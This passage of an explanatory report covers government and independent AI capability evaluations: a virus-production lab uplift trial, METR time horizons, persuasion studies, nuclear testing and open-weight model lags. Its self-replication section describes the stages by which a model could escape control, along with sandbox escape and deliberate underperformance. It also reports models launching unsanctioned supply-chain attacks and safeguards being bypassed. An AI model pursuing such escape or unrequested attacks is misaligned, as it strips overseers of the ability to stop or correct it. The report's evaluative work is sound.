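### The 2025 laboratory trial

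Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues describe. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, which means many already knew some biology.

All 153 participants had four hours of training in how to use models before Active Site assigned them to groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Each person could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks.

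The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure of success was whether they completed three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Staff mixed the samples from the two groups and assessed them under code names. The two people who collected the samples knew who was in which group but took no part in the assessment.

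| Outcome | With models | Internet alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

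Active Site assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were too high for the internet group and much too high for the model group. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

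The evidence that models help is strongest for growing cells, but it is not conclusive. If models made no difference, a lead at least as large as the one among all participants would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended regularly, the figure is 2.5%, below the usual 5% threshold. But excluding those who dropped out could make the randomly assigned groups less comparable, because having a model might affect who stays. The researchers also tested four tasks separately. If the tests were independent and models had no effect, the chance of at least one result falling below the threshold would be nearly one in five.

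People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to an AI model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it suggests that the AI models gave a modest benefit. Very large benefits from the models of mid-2025 look unlikely,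 at least for people like these participants.

### Why the written and hands-on results differ

Chance and low success rates probably do not explain the whole difference between AISI's result and Active Site's. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people in the model group would have finished, not four. Growing cells is a better comparison because most participants managed it. The odds ratio for that task was about 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5, which is entirely below AISI's estimate of 4.7.

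The two studies measured different things. By late 2024, models could write feasible protocols themselves, so a novice in AISI's study could have submitted one almost unchanged. Active Site's participants had to find out what to do, do it, notice problems and ask useful questions about them.

Many novices did not use the models fully. By mid-2025, models gave better advice than experts based on laboratory photographs in AISI's tests, but 40% of Active Site's model group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

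It is unclear whether using the models more would have helped. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no sample sizes or success rates, and the pattern may only reflect keen participants both asking more questions and working harder. In Active Site's trial, neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells, but the estimate for heavier use was too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

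Experience in the laboratory also made the model group less confident in the models. Between the second and eighth weeks, its members came to think the models were helping them less, while members of the internet group increasingly thought a model would have helped. In the study of digital tasks, by contrast, people with models reported more confidence than the control group on every task. A failed experiment gives feedback that a written answer doesn't, so a novice working on paper may not find out that a model's advice was wrong.

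### Missing skills or bad advice?

A common explanation for the weak laboratory result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a thing rather than reading about it. If this is the main obstacle, models that only give advice may not help novices much, even as the models' scores improve. If the main obstacle is bad advice from the models, the uplift could grow quickly.

The strongest evidence of bad advice comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis of the trial's records by SecureBio and RAND. It examines the DNA assembly task, which began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures seemed to happen at the laboratory bench.

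But many people had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose a method that could not work. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

If everyone who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, better advice could have made a large difference on this task. It was also the only task in which a larger share of the internet group than of the model group completed the final step, which is consistent with the models having misled people.

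Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their reanalysis can't show how much greater, because better advice in reply to old questions doesn't necessarily lead to success in the laboratory. They also traced failures only in the model group, so the reanalysis doesn't show how many failures the internet group could have avoided.

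Other SecureBio scientists doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience. Their argument is based on expert judgement from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than on a test.

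Active Site's results support part of their argument. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it with no instruction. But more than 90% of participants failed to complete all three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. The reanalysis shows that bad advice caused some of those failures. Inexperience could still explain many others, since 17 of the 29 people who made workable choices failed to assemble the DNA.

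### How far the designs can be trusted

Testers do not yet have an official American standard for such studies, because NIST's guidance on measuring uplift (SP 2400-801) is still a draft open for comment. Academic guidelines appeared in May. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a social science framework that distinguishes four kinds of validity: whether the data are strong enough for the conclusion, whether the model caused the difference, whether the task measures the intended skill, and whether the result applies to other people and settings. It also adds a principle on transparency and repeatability.

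The main strengths of Active Site's trial are its causal evidence and its transparency. The researchers registered its main outcome in advance and finished their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. They also disclosed that they had lowered the threshold for success in the virus production task after the trial ended. They were still blind to the groups when they lowered it, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one. Only four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools for help, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

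The trial's main weakness is the small number of successes. Success rates near zero leave little room to see a difference, just as scores near 100% do when models are tested. A larger group, an easier task or more time would each help. The step-by-step record partly solves the problem because it shows how far people got before they failed.

AISI's protocol study has the opposite strengths. Its statistical evidence of a benefit is strong, because the whole confidence interval lies above a doubling of the odds. But writing a protocol is only part of what an experiment requires, and AISI has published too little about its method for others to repeat the study. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a full account would describe a dangerous procedure. Participant numbers and success rates would reveal much less, and AISI says it aims to publish more of its results on laboratory work.

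The results may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with a model's help. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, which made the work easier. But they also worked alone, could not study the tasks outside their sessions and had only four hours of training with models. A determined group with more time might get considerably more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

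Another problem is the age of the models tested. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end. The results appeared in February 2026. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of o3 on SecureBio's virology test. A government that waits for a trial like this before it acts will usually be acting on evidence about models that developers have already replaced.

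## What other capabilities do security agencies track?

Security agencies also want to know whether models can carry out long software projects alone, copy themselves to other computers, change people's political opinions, or help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The evidence is strongest for software. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025, they succeeded over 40% of the time. The nuclear findings that developers and the US government published in 2024 and 2025 are too sparse to show any trend.

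### Autonomous software work

AISI tests models on software engineering and on simplified versions of AI research for two reasons. An agent that can work on software for days could also run a long hacking campaign or build the tools for one. It could also do much of the work of AI research, which might speed up progress in every other skill that governments worry about.

AISI reported that the most advanced models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025 on well-defined software tasks that experts estimated would take a person at least an hour.

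METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model completes half the time, show a similar trend. METR puts the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version at 3.6 minutes and that of o3, from April 2025, at about two hours. If each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8, as in the earlier example, GPT-4 would complete about 8% of one-hour tasks and o3 about 65%. AISI's rates are lower, as expected, because its category also includes tasks much longer than an hour.

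When METR first published its trend in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At the earlier rate, the best horizon would have reached only about seven hours by then. Rising from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, but this is only a rough check because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in between.

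As with AISI's hacking trends, the estimates of seven months and 3.6 months differ partly because they cover different years. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 was still about six and a half months.

For example, people took 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from sample files. An eight-hour task was to rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies so that they run on a graphics processor, making the program 30 times faster. A 27-hour task would fill more than three working days.

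Kwa and colleagues compared samples of failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The samples aren't strictly comparable because o1 failed at harder tasks, but the drop in repeated mistakes is large. This improvement helps explain why horizons grew so quickly, since a long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong and it must recover from most of them.

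METR's estimates for the newest models are noisy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate led Cotra (2026) to write, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

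#### How far the software results carry over to ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and have a result that software can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

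METR later found a larger gap, with agents performing substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Code can pass every test and still be unusable because it is badly documented or breaks something that the tests don't cover.

The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, and that they matched or beat skilled people on most coding and optimisation tasks.

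The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared estimated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. He also calculated that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

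Naam estimated METR horizons for these models from their scores on a general index of AI capability, rather than using horizons METR had measured, so an error in the conversion would carry over into the ratios. Four months is also a short period for comparing growth rates. The size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap of this kind fits METR's own warnings about tidy tasks. For a security agency, results on tidy tasks matter most when an attacker's task is also easy to check, such as whether a program has broken into a server.

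### Self-replication

If a model could copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, the developer could no longer switch it off or correct it. AISI treats self-copying as one of the abilities a model would need to escape human control, along with deliberately underperforming on tests.

AISI's benchmark for it, RepliBench, has 20 tasks that each represent part of the process. An agent might have to pass the identity checks that a financial service makes on new customers, or buy computing time from a cloud provider. AISI reports a trend for 11 of the 20 tasks. These fall into four stages:

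- obtaining the model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model
- obtaining computers to run it on
- copying the model to those computers
- keeping it running there

The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on these 11 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two frontier models had passed 60%. AISI gives no comparable trend for the other nine tasks, so it is unclear whether progress on the full benchmark was as fast.

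Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves to new machines and keep access to them. An average of 60% can overstate how close a model is to replicating because, as in a network attack, it would have to complete every stage in order and do so unnoticed.

The tasks are also simplified. AISI warns that a model that passes them may still fail on the real internet, and in December 2025 it considered real-world success unlikely. A fully realistic test would require letting an agent try to spread to other people's computers, which no responsible tester would do.

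RepliBench measures whether a model can do these things when a tester tells it to. It doesn't measure whether a model would try without instructions, and by December 2025 AISI had no evidence of any model doing so. That finding is now a year old, and newer models have taken other harmful actions that nobody asked for. According to AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack (one made through software that other people rely on) during the hacking evaluation that led to AISI's August disclosure. In simulations published in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than the company's earlier models. Supply-chain attacks aren't self-replication, but these results make it harder to assume that a model able to replicate itself would do so only on request.

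In March 2026, AISI also released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers and developers run them. An agent that can't get out has little opportunity to use the skills that RepliBench tests.

### Political persuasion

AISI measures how much a conversation with a model changes people's opinions, because a persuasive chatbot could help a government influence another country's election. Governments can already pay people to argue online, but a chatbot could hold far more conversations at once and at much lower cost.

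Its main study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, the researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion on an issue before and after discussing it with a model. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in opinion, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group.

Larger models were more persuasive. The researchers gave open models of different sizes the same further training, to separate the effect of size from that of how developers refine their models. Persuasiveness still rose with the amount of computing used in the original training. It also rose among the leading companies' models, though the researchers relied on outside estimates of size for some of them.

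Further training aimed at persuasion made more difference than model size. It made models up to 51% more persuasive, while instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so if an ordinary model moved opinions by eight percentage points, a 51% increase would bring that to about 12. With such training, small open models could rival much larger ones. A hostile group would therefore not need a leading company's model, and that company's safeguards would do little to stop it.

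The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It also made models less accurate, as did training them to persuade. Presumably a model that makes many factual claims soon runs out of accurate ones, and the person it is talking to has little time to check them.

The relationship between size and accuracy is less clear than AISI implies by listing scale among the factors that can make models less accurate. Among the open models given identical further training, the larger ones were more accurate. The companies' own models varied widely, and some of the newest were only about as accurate as much smaller ones. This suggests that the inaccuracy comes more from how companies refine their models than from size itself.

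These persuasion results don't form a trend over time like the ones for hacking or software. AISI plots persuasiveness against training compute instead of release date, and gives no doubling time. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, whereas a real campaign would first have to get voters' attention.

AISI studied how chatbots affect voters who use them for information, when nobody has set the chatbots up to persuade. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of those who used chatbots said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In randomised trials, chatbots increased people's belief in accurate information and reduced their belief in misinformation by almost the same amount as ordinary web searches did.

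The two studies are compatible because a chatbot can inform people about as well as a search engine in ordinary use and still mislead them when someone has trained or instructed it to win an argument. AISI notes that other studies have found larger effects on belief in misinformation, so the result for ordinary use is not settled.

### Nuclear and radiological knowledge

A model with expertise in nuclear weapon design could help a state or group with a nuclear programme solve technical problems. The programme would still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to make or obtain. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, takes much less expertise to build, and hospitals and industry use some of the suitable materials.

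AISI does not list nuclear weapons among the areas it tests. In the United States, assessing AI models for nuclear risks is mainly the job of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and tries to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. It began assessing Anthropic's models for these risks in 2024.

The best-known public result of that partnership is a classifier, a safeguard program that sorts nuclear-related conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had worked on the classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. This figure does not measure how well a model without the classifier would answer dangerous questions.

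In early 2025, OpenAI's system cards reported its models' scores on nuclear and radiological questions. OpenAI used only unclassified information, so the questions could not cover much of what a weapon designer would need to know. That April, the company moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks most closely to a group for further research.

American law makes it hard to create better public tests. Much information about nuclear weapon design is classified as soon as someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A developer without clearance cannot legally hold the correct answers to a realistic test, and NNSA experts who know the answers cannot publish them. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, so officials may know considerably more than the public.

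### Why some areas have much more evidence than others

Automatic scoring explains much of the difference. Software can score hacking puzzles and all of METR's original tasks, so testers can repeat them on every new model. When the task is to design a useful experiment, an expert has to judge every attempt.

Measurements of AI progress are also biased because developers train models with the same kind of automatic checks used to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and developers adjust it to favour the methods that succeeded, which is easiest when a computer can recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The areas with the most data are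 therefore likely to be those where models improve fastest, and a government should not apply a doubling time measured on software tasks to persuasion or laboratory work.

**Testing takes time and labor** even where scoring is automatic. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails and people must check suspicious successes for cheating. Timing human experts is slower still. In January 2026, METR had no human timings for 26 of its tasks that take eight hours or more. Getting one successful attempt at each would take at least 208 hours of skilled work, and about twice that if half the attempts failed. Persuasion studies can use less skilled participants but need thousands of them, so AISI could hardly repeat its full study for each new model.

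**Secrecy**, both government and commercial, limits the evidence. Hacking has a long tradition of public competitions, which lets outsiders build tests without seeing the government's. Nuclear weapon design has no such tradition. AI developers also keep commercial secrets, especially about how much AI is speeding up their own research. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined this at Anthropic with unusually broad access. According to Newsroom America, it concluded that AI might be doubling the company's pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR added that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation,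 so outside researchers might have read it differently.

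## How far behind the frontier are open-weight and Chinese models?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Estimates of the gap across a wider range of skills run from four to eight months. The estimates depend heavily on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, has been estimated to be two, five or eight months behind.

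### Why governments count in months

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. If the lag is six months, defenders have roughly six months from the release of a closed model with a new hacking skill until anyone can download a model with the same skill.

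Defenders benefit most from the lag between closed and open-weight models if they can use the closed model themselves. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But attackers may not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, because closed models' safeguards can fail. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although one system took more than seven hours of expert work.

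Some open-weight models offer little resistance to misuse even before anyone modifies them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published that analysis, but CAISI's result for the earlier model is consistent with it.

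### Open against closed, and China against America

AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, which matters for misuse. CAISI's charts instead compare Chinese models with American ones, a gap that matters more for economic and military rivalry.

In late 2025, the strongest open-weight model was sometimes American. CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. gpt-oss scored higher on the hacking benchmark Cybench, 49.5% to 40.0%, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on another, CVE-Bench, 50.5% to 42.2%.

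The leading open-weight models that the two institutes assessed in 2026 were all Chinese, so the results help estimate both the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag. The two can differ slightly for the same model. For example, Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October 2026 and published the weights in November, so the model's open-weight lag was about a month longer than its Chinese lag.

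### Estimates across all skills

AISI estimated in December 2025 that the general gap between open and closed models was four to eight months. It used outside data to measure how long an open model took to match or beat each leading closed model. The lag was four months on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and at most eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suggested that the two results might differ because developers outside the leading group tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks.

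This method can understate the lag because it leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet, and those may turn out to have the longest lags. AISI marked such models separately on one of its charts. It also found that the gap narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025, but that the size of the gap since then depended on the tests.

The gap varied by subject in CAISI's early assessments. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking. Two months later, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, it scored 40%, well below GPT-5's 74% and also below the 47% of Claude Opus 4, which was then more than five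 months old.

In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Later that month, the research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score and found that the best open-weight models since January had been four months behind closed ones on average.

### One model, several lags

In AISI's earlier internal hacking tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier. AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months is based mainly on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

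CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This put it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. One weakness, which affected only the overall score, was rewriting programs in other languages. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of this skill, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

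AISI also estimated a four-month gap on its separate hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, and Opus 4.6 was still the closest match when AISI used its full set of tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. On AISI's simulated networks, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the next step was too hard or the model had trouble sustaining a long attack.

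| Open-weight model | Tests | Closest comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
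| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |

AISI's range of four to seven months does not cover all of its results. V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones, a simulated network, than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best model at hacking when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore longer than seven months. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has few of them.

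### Five months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro?

The main reason for the difference is that AISI's five months covers separate hacking tasks only, while CAISI's eight months covers hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's scores show that V4 Pro's weaknesses were concentrated in a few tests:

| CAISI test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
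| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 90% | 91% |
| Other science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 96–97% | 92–95% |

The range of subjects cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did poorly on CAISI's hacking puzzles. These may have been harder than AISI's tasks. CAISI chose 285 difficult puzzles, whereas 43 of the 70 tasks in AISI's comparison are at its two easier levels. A model that struggles only with hard puzzles would fall less far behind on AISI's set.

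Matching a model to an older one is also imprecise. Leading models come out months apart, so a small change in score can change the closest match and shift the estimated lag by several months.

Sampling error explains little of the difference, and the choice of tests matters much more. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points on its ability scale, plus or minus 28. If GPT-5 was at about the same level, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would shift the lag by only about half a month.

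CAISI's choice of tests and weights is the easiest part of its result to criticise. It gave the five subjects equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. Among the nine tests in CAISI's table, the three on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind Opus 4.6 carried half the weight. Two of these, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. CAISI had also not yet released a detailed description of PortBench when it published the result.

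The American government also has a stake in the answer. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its September 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates".

CAISI has good reason to use private tests, because models may have seen public questions in training. DeepSeek also had an interest in the result, and on the benchmarks it chose, V4 Pro looked about level with American models released only two months earlier. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. It also reproduced the GPQA score DeepSeek reported, to check that it was running the model correctly.

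A set of tests fixed in advance can still happen to suit American models. But V4 Pro also fell short on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as public, so the private tests do not explain the whole gap. CAISI has also published results less favorable to American developers, and its estimate of a four-month hacking lag for GLM-5.2 matches AISI's. There is little sign that CAISI distorted the scores, but V4 Pro's eight-month lag is specific to one mix of tests. By July, CAISI's list no longer included ARC-AGI-2, so GLM-5.2's six-month lag is not strictly comparable with V4 Pro's.

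### Price

An open-weight model that is months behind may still be more useful to an attacker if it is much cheaper to run. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

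CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that was neither significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. AISI compared the open-weight models with the closed models whose hacking performance they had matched, and found larger savings. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

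A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would help if the model failed at different points each time, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

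A model with a low price per token can still be too large to run at home. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), far too many for an ordinary computer. An attacker without data-centre hardware would have to rent it or use a hosting company, which might notice the misuse.

### Jumps at the frontier

Testers calculate a model's lag from the date when closed models reached the same level, so the lag does not measure how far ahead closed models are now. In Epoch AI's data, open-weight models were four months behind on average, but the average gap in ability was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. The gap was large despite the short lag because some closed models had improved very quickly.

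The biggest recent jump in AI hacking ability came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's July estimate of the open-weight lag leaves out both models, because it compared open-weight models with closed ones from February and earlier. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. The lag behind the April models will keep growing until an open-weight model matches them.

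Kimi K3 did not fully catch up with the top American models. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on browser flaws, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The top American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

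On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed reported. The institutes did not convert these scores into a lag in months, but Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps with the same token limit, which suggests a lag of about five months on this test. That is within AISI's range for earlier models, even though Kimi K3 was far behind the best models of July.

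The Decoder suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible for Kimi K3, but in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 was less far behind the frontier in hacking than overall.

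Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights later. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking in an assessment published on 17 September. They also found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks by itself. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. This would put it at about the level of the best closed models in January or February, before the April jump. A model can therefore build complete attacks without matching Mythos Preview across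 a range of hacking tests.

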